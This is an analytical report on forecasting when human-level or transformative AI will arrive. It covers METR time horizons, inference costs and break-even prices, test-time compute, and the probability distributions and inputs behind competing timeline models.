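Doubling the length of a task may not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AIs without assuming that it does. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By the end of 2024, o1 had already reached 39 minutes, so the easier range below 30 minutes can't explain the acceleration since then.

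### How long a horizon is long enough

Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. The two differ by about ten doublings, which would take three years at the current rate and six at the original rate.

The uncertainty arises because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the result as a whole. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, but only a half to a third as long as METR's on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The same model could therefore have a horizon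 of a day, a week or several months, depending on the work.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a much wider gap. It compares extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam infers the horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may explain part of the difference from Redwood Research's estimate. If an Automated Coder needs a given horizon on real company tasks, a gap of two or three times delays it by four to six months at the current doubling time, and a gap of 33 to 41 times by about a year and a half.

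A long coding horizon would not show that AI can choose research directions, which the model's middle stage requires. The November update included a more direct test of this ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

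### When tasks become too long to measure

METR can locate a 50% horizon only if its suite contains tasks that the agent usually fails. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted the suite, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For the longest tasks, METR more often had to guess how long people would take instead of measuring it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

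The longer tasks in the November update let METR measure longer horizons, but they also cost more to time. Timing three people on a one-month task takes three months of skilled work, and a suite needs many such tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the human time METR has to buy for each new set of tasks would grow tenfold a year. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have almost given up measuring horizons by 2027. His project now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher that same year, and without new measurements forecasters could not tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or heading for infinity.

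## The compute needed to run human-level AI

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can finish, but not the cost of finishing them. An agent that does a programmer's monthly work for $1,000 of compute could replace the programmer, while one that needs $1 million would only demonstrate that AI can do the work. Forecasts based on training compute alone give a single date, although two events matter: when a developer trains a system that can do human-level work, and when running it becomes cheaper than paying people to do the same work.

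Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on one token takes. The 83-trillion-parameter model in the Direct Approach's worked example would need about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per token. At the 2023 price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, generating a 5,600-token paper would cost about $2.30, while training the model would cost about $50 trillion. If models worked this way, anyone who could afford to train one could easily afford to run it.

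But the calculation assumes that the model writes the paper in one attempt, without reasoning first. The part of inference compute spent on longer reasoning or repeated attempts is called test-time compute. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each token in the paper, the price rises to $2,300.

### Replacing training compute with test-time compute

Developers use test-time compute because it can make up for a smaller training run. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Repeated attempts help only if someone can easily pick out the right answer, for example by running a test on a program. Longer reasoning can help without an outside check because the model can correct some of its mistakes as it goes.

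In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson studied several such techniques for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives their rule of thumb, that each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude if the other increases by somewhat more than one. When a program can check the answers, they thought a developer could reduce training compute by three orders of magnitude by increasing inference compute by six, but they expected this to be possible for few economically important tasks.

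*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match models trained with ten times as much compute, which used 111,300. The paper reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

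Even 14 probably overstates the extra compute, because smaller models use less compute per token. If both groups had divided their training compute between parameters and training data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the smaller models would have 2.8 times fewer parameters and use only about five times as much inference compute. The comparison also uses the best models in each group, whatever their age, so it may attribute some algorithmic progress to compute.

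Other estimates suggest that inference compute is a weaker substitute for training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a Forethought essay by Toby Ord, estimates that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. Matching a tenfold larger training run would then take 10 to 100 times more inference compute. GATE assumes it would take 100 times more.

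The exchange also has a limit, which Epoch AI puts at a few orders of magnitude. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any token budget. Models seem to reach this limit sooner on hard tasks. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On the easier tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. This makes it harder to reach human-level work by running a modest model for longer, since the tasks that remain are the hardest ones.

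Developers who expect to run a model heavily also train it differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits scaling laws for choosing the model's size, its training tokens and the number of attempts together. The best choice is a smaller model trained on more text than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, because each attempt then takes less compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers have moved in this direction, with models shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the recommended size.

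### What one task costs

The cost of getting a task done by AI is

cost = attempts × (tokens per attempt × price per token + checking)

A research task that takes a skilled person three hours costs $450 at $150 an hour. Suppose an agent uses 10 million tokens per attempt, and someone spends half an hour, or $75, checking each result.

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that take people two to four hours. If each attempt independently has a 46% chance of success, an agent needs 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2, attempts on average to complete a task.

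| Price per million tokens | Tokens | Checking | Total | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,174 | $163 | $2,337 | $450 |
| $10 | $217 | $163 | $380 | $450 |
| $1 | $22 | $163 | $185 | $450 |

The agent breaks even at about $13 per million tokens. If the price starts at $100 and falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for a fixed level of performance, it breaks even after nine and a half months. A starting price of $1,000 would delay this by another 11 months, as would a task that took ten times as many tokens.

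Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of checking. If checking took 90 minutes per attempt, it alone would cost $489, and the agent would never break even, however cheap its tokens were. Human help also adds to the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also optimistic. METR found that GPT-5 always failed at about a third of tasks near its time horizon, and retrying would not help with those. A more careful manager would let the agent try once and give the task to a person if it failed. The attempt is worth making if it costs less than the success rate times the human cost, which is 0.46 × $450, or $207. At $10 per million tokens, an attempt costs $175 with checking, so it is narrowly worth making. In March, when the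 success rate was 23%, the limit would have been $104. Part of the doubling in the success rate may come from OpenAI's researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models.

METR (2026) measured the "expenditure horizon" of AI agents, the budget at which people and agents achieve equal improvement. On larger budgets, people achieve more for the same money. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with leading contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400. METR let six agents each spend more than $10,000, and their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000. The gains reported by the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR remeasured them.

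Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR thinks that even a much more efficient set-up would probably not have raised the largest speed-up the agents achieved. The agents found the easy improvements and then ran out of them. METR measured agents working alone on one problem, and a person and an agent working together might do better than either alone.

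### Falling prices and rising bills

Estimates of how fast prices fall at a fixed level of ability vary widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the 13-fold rate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is six times as fast as the price of computing fell. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cost of running a combined index of benchmarks and found a median fall of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold after weighting the estimates by their precision and dropping an outlier.

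| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | Cheaper chips alone | 6.8 years |
| 13× | Roodman | 11 months |
| 27× | Ruiloba Portilla, weighted | 8 months |
| 73× | Ruiloba Portilla, median | 6 months |

At any of the three fast rates, an expensive new system would reach its break-even date within a year or two of its arrival. But those rates are for benchmarks that AI can already do, and many of the savings come from small models catching up with older large ones, so real work may not become cheaper as quickly.

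Meanwhile, spending at the frontier is rising because people give agents longer tasks and run more of them. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026 at API prices (the list prices for outside customers). In October the median was $2,400 a day. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) describes the same trend, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers at $23,000 a day.

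At $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for two people's working day. List prices probably exceed what the computation costs OpenAI, and its researchers don't pay the bill. A better test is what they would give up to keep their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team that cut its headcount by 40% and spent $2,400 a day on agents for each remaining member would break even if each researcher cost $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year. At list prices, the agents would therefore pay for themselves only on a very highly paid team. The survey question was hypothetical, so this estimate is rough.

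Expensive runs can still be good value when the result is rare. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at API prices, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. The same money would buy about 670 hours of human work at $150 an hour, or roughly four months. Expert reviewers had missed the weakness for two years, so the AI was probably cheaper than human experts.

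Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it. A second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 but took two researchers nearly a month to verify. At 160 hours each, their time would add about $48,000. A company that commissions many such searches also pays for the ones that find nothing.

### Running costs in the forecasting models

Each of the three main simulation models includes running costs, but none estimates when AI will cost less than human workers. In the Full Takeoff Model, a chip shortage delays automation even after a large enough training run, because developers need to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does a task. An optional setting in the model lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

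In GATE, a digital worker doing the hardest task uses 10^24 FLOP a year, which would cost about $2.5 million at 2023 prices. A person paid $150 an hour for 2,000 hours costs $300,000. An AI in GATE can therefore be capable of a task but cost about eight times as much as a well-paid expert.

The AI Futures Model accounts for running costs in its milestone by limiting an Automated Coder to 5% of the company's compute. For Anthropic, which spends roughly $40 billion a year on compute, that is $2 billion. With an illustrative 2,000 programmers, that would be $1 million per programmer, so an AI could meet the test while costing more than three times as much as a $300,000 programmer. This is reasonable for a milestone about AI research, because a leading lab would gladly pay that much for faster progress, but the date is a poor guide to when an ordinary software firm would switch to AI programmers.

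### How many AI workers the chips can support

An individual firm can buy as many tokens as it can afford, but the world as a whole cannot run more AI workers than its chips support:

AI workers = compute available for inference / compute per worker

GATE's stock of compute for early 2025 would support only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks. The table shows how long it would take to support more if computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year.

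| Workers on the hardest tasks | Chips alone | With software gains of 1.7× a year | With software gains of 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 billion | 9.6 years | 6.7 years | 3.9 years |

GATE's simulation starts with the 1.7-fold rate. The sixfold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measured gains in training that may not carry over to running models. Easier tasks need far less compute, so the number of agents depends on the work they do. Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

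Counting FLOP may also overstate what the chips can do, because a chip generating text often waits for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that compares hardware by memory and communication as well as by FLOP per second.

A limited stock of chips can also delay the break-even date. If demand for tokens keeps outgrowing the capacity to produce them, chip owners can charge more. The price would then depend on what the work is worth to the highest bidders, and firms with less valuable work would keep employing people even if the computation cost little to produce.

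### Earlier arrival and slower spread

Test-time compute therefore seems to bring the first human-level system forward while delaying its wide use. If developers can make up for a tenfold smaller training run by using 14 times as many tokens per task, they build that system about a year earlier, assuming effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year. But each task then costs up to 14 times as much, and the same chips can do as little as a fourteenth of the work. In GATE, test-time compute can make up for a training run at most 300 times smaller. At that limit, the system arrives 2.4 years earlier, but each task takes 90,000 times as much inference compute.

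Test-time compute lengthens the wait between first arrival and wide use, but it doesn't necessarily postpone wide use. In the extreme case, a 13-fold yearly price fall would take about 4.4 years to make up for the extra inference. But after 2.4 years the developer could afford the larger training run and would no longer need the expensive version, so wide use would begin at about the same time as without test-time compute.

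Wide use is postponed only if the expensive systems take chips that would otherwise have gone into the larger training run. Developers have a reason to avoid this. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer splits 2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly between training a model and running copies of it. Doubling either half doubles output, so doubling both quadruples it. Putting all the extra compute into inference would increase output by less.

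The early systems could even bring wide use forward. A few thousand costly AI researchers could improve algorithms and chips long before firms could afford AI accountants. Developers can also have a model use long reasoning to write high-quality training examples, then use them to train a model of similar size that needs less reasoning to do as well. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for this loop are in place, but public data don't show whether companies are running it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences depend on whether labs use the extra inference to serve customers or to train better models.

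The claim that test-time compute makes human-level AI arrive earlier is also open to doubt. If a smaller model's scores level off with longer reasoning before it reaches human level on the hardest tasks, more reasoning does not bring the date forward, and the developer has to wait for the full training run. Forecasters who lower their compute requirement to allow for test-time compute therefore assume that it substitutes for training compute at the same rate in months of open-ended work as it does on exam questions.

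## Probability distributions over the compute requirement

Test-time compute can lower a training requirement by at most two or three orders of magnitude. The uncertainty about the requirement itself is much larger, so forecasters spread their probability over a wide range of values.

These models give the range of the compute requirement in orders of magnitude because errors in the inputs multiply. In the Direct Approach, k-performance divided by the slowdown factor gives the length of text that must fool an ideal judge, and the requirement grows with roughly the 6.5th power of that length. If the slowdown factor is set twice too high, the estimated requirement is therefore about 90 times too low. On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and the sum of several independent errors tends towards a bell curve. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a lognormal distribution.

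### Three ways to spread the probability

Epoch AI builds its distribution by simulation, using lognormal inputs from polls of its staff. The polled inputs for the compute requirement are the slowdown factor (median 53, middle 70% from 9.8 to 290) and k-performance (80% range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens). Each round of the simulation randomly draws both, along with the scaling law's constants.

The result is easy to approximate by hand if the two polled inputs are independent and the scaling law keeps DeepMind's original constants. The middle of the k-performance range is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers, so the median requirement is about 10^35 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^31 for one paper. The standard deviation is 0.71 orders of magnitude for the slowdown factor and 0.80 for k-performance, so it is √(0.71² + 0.80²), or 1.07, for their ratio. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a standard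 deviation of 7 orders of magnitude for the requirement. If the distribution is a bell curve on a log scale, its middle 80% runs from 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP.

Cotra instead mixed several distributions, one for each biological anchor. She gave 30% of the weight to a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days, 20% to the version with shorter planning and 15% to the one with longer planning. The genome and evolution anchors got 10% each, and the single human lifetime got 5%. The last 10% covers requirements above all the anchors. Cotra assumed that in those cases transformative AI would not arrive this century, so her forecast can't exceed 90% by 2100, however fast compute grows.

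A log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude the same probability, which suits someone who is confident of the lower and upper limits but has no idea where between them the requirement lies. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* sets the lower limit at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks of debugging, and the upper limit at 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of the compute used by evolution. It reserves 20% of the probability for higher requirements, so each of the 20 orders of magnitude gets 4%. By 2020 the largest runs had covered 2.7 of them without success, leaving 89% of the probability. If a dollar bought 100 times more compute by 2036 and spending on the largest run reached $100 million, developers would cover another 3.3 orders of magnitude. The chance of success by then would be 3.3 × 4% / 89%, or about 15%, rising to 29% if spending reached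 $100 billion.

The weakness of the log-uniform distribution is that its probabilities depend entirely on its endpoints. Moving the upper endpoint from 10^41 to 10^51 would cut the probability of each order of magnitude from 4% to 2.7%, even though nobody would have learned anything about the requirements in the original range.

### Allowing for the upper bound

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute requirement, so Epoch AI multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between 10^25 FLOP and each requirement by five-sevenths. In the hand calculation, this lowers the median from 10^35 to about 10^32.2 FLOP.

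The correction is larger for higher requirements. It lowers 10^30 by 1.4 orders of magnitude and 10^40 by 4.3. The second reduction arguably exceeds what Epoch AI's view allows, which is that the bound is at most a few orders of magnitude too high. The correction also raises requirements below 10^25, which makes little sense if the original figure is an upper bound.

The rescaling also reduces the standard deviation from 7 orders of magnitude to 5. Subtracting a fixed three orders of magnitude would have corrected the bias without changing the spread. The rescaling narrows the forecast without new evidence, and most of the probability it moves comes from the very high requirements that produce late dates.

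### Updating on what has not happened

Rescaling leaves about 7% of the probability below 10^25 FLOP, so the distribution still allows that the compute available in 2023 was enough to train transformative AI. The simplest fix is to remove all probability below the largest training run so far and scale up the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu reject this because it would rule out a requirement just below 10^25 FLOP while making one just above it more likely. Anyone who saw a 10^25 FLOP run fall far short would also doubt that 1.1 × 10^25 was enough.

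Cotra had already used a gradual cutoff, giving no weight to requirements below the 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind used for AlphaStar, full weight to those above 10^27, and steadily rising weight in between. She reasoned that AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and that companies would have spent far more if they had expected a slightly larger run to transform the economy.

Epoch AI treats arrival as a Poisson process, in which an event can happen at any moment at a rate that depends on conditions. The rate rises with the 0.3 power of compute, so it doubles for every tenfold increase. The requirement T is the size of run at which transformative AI would arrive at an average rate of once a year. The chance that t years of runs of size C pass without an arrival is then

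exp(−t × (C / T)^0.3)

Epoch AI used eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one at 10^25 as inputs. It chose the exponent of 0.3 only to set how smooth the update is.

To update on a 10^26 FLOP run, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each possible requirement by the chance that a year with such a run would pass without transformative AI if that requirement were correct. The new probabilities add up to less than 100%, so the forecaster scales them all up by the same factor. The table shows the multipliers under each rule, with Cotra's slope moved up to start at 10^26.

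| Requirement (FLOP) | Simple truncation | Cotra's slope | Poisson rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10^27 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 10^28 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 10^30 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 10^34 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Truncating the rescaled distribution moves its median from 10^32.2 to 10^32.9, and applying the Poisson rule instead moves it to 10^33.2. The chance that the requirement lies between 10^26 and 10^30 is 25% after truncation and 20% after the Poisson rule. The Poisson rule probably overstates the evidence from recent runs, because a model released a month ago has had no time to transform an economy.

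The update also makes the forecast lopsided. Convergence Analysis could move the interactive model's median decades later by changing the polled inputs, but could not move it earlier than 2025, because the model already excluded most lower compute requirements.

### When the gains come from algorithms

Epoch AI states its requirement for 2023 algorithms, but this calculation counts a FLOP in 2026 the same as a FLOP in 2023. The difference is large if most of the recent improvement in models has come from better algorithms, as Kaplan reports for Anthropic's. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute sixfold a year, or about 216-fold over three years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

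Repeating the Poisson update with that figure raises the median requirement to about 10^34. But the remaining distance is 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 7.2, because effective compute has risen more than the estimated requirement.

The forecaster must also decide whether algorithms that raised benchmark scores would help as much with transformative work. Epoch AI multiplies the yearly gain, in orders of magnitude, by a polled "domain transfer" factor with a median of about 0.66. That would shrink the 216-fold gain to about 35-fold, so the fact that a 10^26 run did not transform the economy would rule out a smaller range of compute requirements.

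Future growth also becomes harder to project. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects that capabilities may improve faster as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. A forecast that tracked only physical compute would miss this. In Epoch AI's simulation, however, algorithmic gains level off at a limit taken from a staff poll, with a median of about 160,000 times the starting efficiency. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would approach that limit around 2030, so a forecast driven by algorithmic progress depends heavily on the limit, which is another guess by the staff.

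### From orders of magnitude to years

If effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, or about one order of magnitude, it takes about 20 years to grow by Cotra's 20 orders of magnitude, compared with 36 years at her growth rate. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure about the date despite being very unsure about the requirement, as long as growth stays fast.

Growth in compute can't stay fast indefinitely. The median settings in Epoch AI's simulation cap spending on one training run at about $165 billion, and that cap grows only with the world economy. Once spending and algorithms have reached their limits, compute grows only as chips improve and the economy expands. If chips improve 30% a year and the economy grows 2%, compute grows tenfold in about eight years.

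The table starts from an effective run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2026 and uses the distribution after the Poisson update. In the last column, growth drops to the slow rate at the end of 2031.

| Chance that the requirement is lower | Requirement (FLOP) | Date with steady growth | Date if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^29.8 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 25% | 10^31.6 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 50% | 10^34.0 | 2032 | 2036 |
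| 75% | 10^36.8 | 2035 | 2059 |
| 90% | 10^39.5 | 2037 | 2080 |

The middle 80% of the distribution covers nearly ten orders of magnitude. If compute keeps growing steadily, it crosses this range in under ten years, but if growth slows, the crossing stretches over half a century. The 10% and 25% dates are the same in both cases, because compute reaches those requirements before growth slows. Epoch AI's published dates follow the same pattern, with a median of 2029 that is four years after the 10% date and 55 years before the 90% date.

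The long tail makes it important to check what a published median includes. Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled its date distribution to add up to 100% by 2100, so its figures assumed that transformative AI would arrive by then. Removing that assumption moves every percentile later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* also notes that setting every input to its median can give a quite different date from the median of the simulations.

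### Uncertain inputs

The spread of a simulation's results reflects uncertainty only in the inputs that the forecaster allows to vary. Cotra's forecast used a very wide distribution for the compute requirement but fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the forecast overconfident for this reason, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

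The hand calculation assumed that the slowdown factor and k-performance are independent, but a forecaster who imagines a demanding judge might choose both a low slowdown and a long text. A correlation of −0.5 between them raises the standard deviation of the requirement before rescaling from 7 orders of magnitude to 8.5, and a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 5. A poll that asks about each input separately gives no information about the correlation.

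The method of averaging a poll can change the estimated compute requirement. Barnett and Besiroglu combined their colleagues' estimates with an arithmetic or a geometric mean, whichever seemed more appropriate. For two guesses of 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, the arithmetic mean is 50,500 and the geometric mean is 10,000. Raising each mean to the 6.5th power makes the resulting requirements differ by a factor of nearly 40,000. The geometric mean is the natural choice for guesses that differ by orders of magnitude.

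### Doubt about the model itself

Varying the inputs cannot account for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. Sempere expects most of the uncertainty in the Direct Approach to come from whether scaling laws continue to hold, but every run of the simulation assumes they do.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how much the median date can depend on forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 89 experts. When Hadshar put their forecasts of these two inputs into the Direct Approach, the median date moved from 2036 on Epoch AI's settings at the time to 2065 for the superforecasters and 2052 for the experts.

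| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Their own direct estimate | 3.75% | 16% |

Both rows use the same people's views, so different inputs can't explain the gap between them. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because the direct question required world output to grow more than 15% in a year. The tournament's question about artificial general intelligence drew higher answers, 13% and 25%, but these were still far below the model's output. Most of the forecasters evidently did not believe that enough compute would bring transformative AI. Their doubts should carry somewhat less weight, though, because the superforecasters also expected spending on the largest runs to grow only 6% to 11% a year, and it has roughly tripled annually.

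Forecasters can account for doubt about any one model by averaging over several. Epoch AI asked its staff to weight the best-known forecasting models by how much they trusted each. Davidson gave 30% each to models driven by calendar time, by the amount of research and by compute, and 10% to the chance that human-level AI is impossible. He then updated these weights because human-level AI had not yet arrived. If one model had given a 50% chance of no success by 2020 and another 25%, this update would double the odds of the first relative to the second. His central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 8%, and plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%.

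### Whether the results are probabilities

Epoch AI's 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 is the share of simulated futures in which it arrives by then. The case for calling this share a probability is that people have to plan under uncertainty anyway, and a model at least shows the reasoning behind an estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* could trace Cotra's late date to a particular input, which no one could do with a hunch, because she had written down all her inputs.

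The objection is that the figure looks more precise than the polls behind it. In *What would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?*, a critic of timeline models argues that a forecaster who can't tell from the evidence whether an input's median is 40 or 50 should keep both values and everything in between. The output would then be a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A defender of the models agrees that the inputs are imprecise but replies that building the model still makes the reasoning behind a forecast easier to see.

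The critic is right that the published percentages are best read as conditional on the model and its polls. A reader can turn them into a personal forecast by accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. Someone who gives the Direct Approach a 50% chance of being roughly right, and would otherwise put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 10%, gets 0.5 × 57% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 34%.

For many decisions, the width of the distribution matters more than its median. Participants in *Broad timelines*, an online discussion, debate whether forecasts should span a wide range of dates and whether people should plan for the whole range. Under the slowing-growth figures above, arrival before 2030 is about as likely as arrival after 2059, and a plan built around the 2036 median could fail in either case.

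## Why the models give different arrival dates

Published medians run from 2027 to 2052, and the models behind them differ in nearly every input. The table compares the main models and ends with the three medians that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave for the Automated Coder in August 2026.

| Model | Made in | Milestone | Compute requirement (FLOP) | Yearly growth of effective compute | Does AI speed up its own development? | Median |
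|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 10^35, 2020 algorithms | 3.6× | No | 2052 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 2023 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | 10^36, 2020 algorithms | 5×, later 2.5×, before AI's help | Yes | 2043 |
| Direct Approach | 2023 | Transformative AI | About 10^32, 2023 algorithms | About 9×, until limits bind | No | 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2025 | One-month software tasks at 50% success | None, uses time horizons | Steady to about 2028, then slower | No | 2033 |
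| GATE | 2025 | AI can do all tasks | 10^36.5 | Chosen by the investor | Only by making the world richer | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model | 2025 | Automated Coder | Set from time horizons | Slows over time | Yes | 2029 and 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, updated | 2026 | Automated Coder | Set from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons | Slows over time | Yes | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |

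The requirement and growth rate for the Direct Approach are rough because Epoch AI draws both from wide ranges. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports 2034 for GATE with median inputs, slightly earlier than the 2035 or 2040 that Benzell and Fradkin gave.

Most rows differ in several columns, so comparing the medians can't show what caused a gap. Changing one input while holding the rest fixed shows that input's effect. The causes below are listed roughly from largest effect to smallest, but the size of each effect depends on the other inputs. For example, faster growth makes the arrival date many years earlier if the compute requirement is high, but only a few years earlier if it is low.

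### What counts as arrival

The wording of a survey question can by itself move the median forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task without help, but 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how the surveyors framed the questions.

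Compute models use more precise milestones, with smaller gaps between them. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) assumed that fully automating cognitive tasks takes ten times as much compute as transformative AI. In his model, this higher requirement delays arrival by about two years.

Two milestones can arrive closer together if AI is already speeding up research when it reaches the first one. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in 2030 and a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031.

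Arrival dates differ much more when one milestone depends on what AI can do and the other on how widely people use it. Davidson's three-year takeoff covers only what AI can do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects firms to take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, provided that AI stays under human control. This kind of delay helps explain why Epoch AI published arrival dates of both 2029 and 2045 in the same year.

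### How much compute it takes

Barnett said in 2023 that his central estimate of the compute requirement was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP. Another forecaster ran both ends of that range through Davidson's interactive model and got arrival dates of 2029 and 2044, a difference of about three years per order of magnitude. The forecaster started from the model's preset scenarios, so a few other settings may have differed between the two runs.

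Davidson's own simulations are less sensitive. Between 10^36 and 10^31 FLOP, their median date moves by about two years for each order of magnitude.

Test-time compute can also lower the training requirement. Davidson estimates that it reduces the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, which brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. Two models with the same stated requirement can therefore give dates about five years apart if only one of them lets test-time compute substitute for training compute.

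### How fast effective compute grows

The forecaster who tested Barnett's range then raised the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5 to better match measured algorithmic progress. This moved the arrival date from 2029 to 2027 for the low compute requirement and from 2044 to 2033 for the high one. The date for the high requirement moved more because faster growth had more time to compound.

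Most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson assumed 2.5 years because he expected progress towards general AI to be slower than progress in a narrow field. He estimated that a faster rate would make his dates two to five years earlier.

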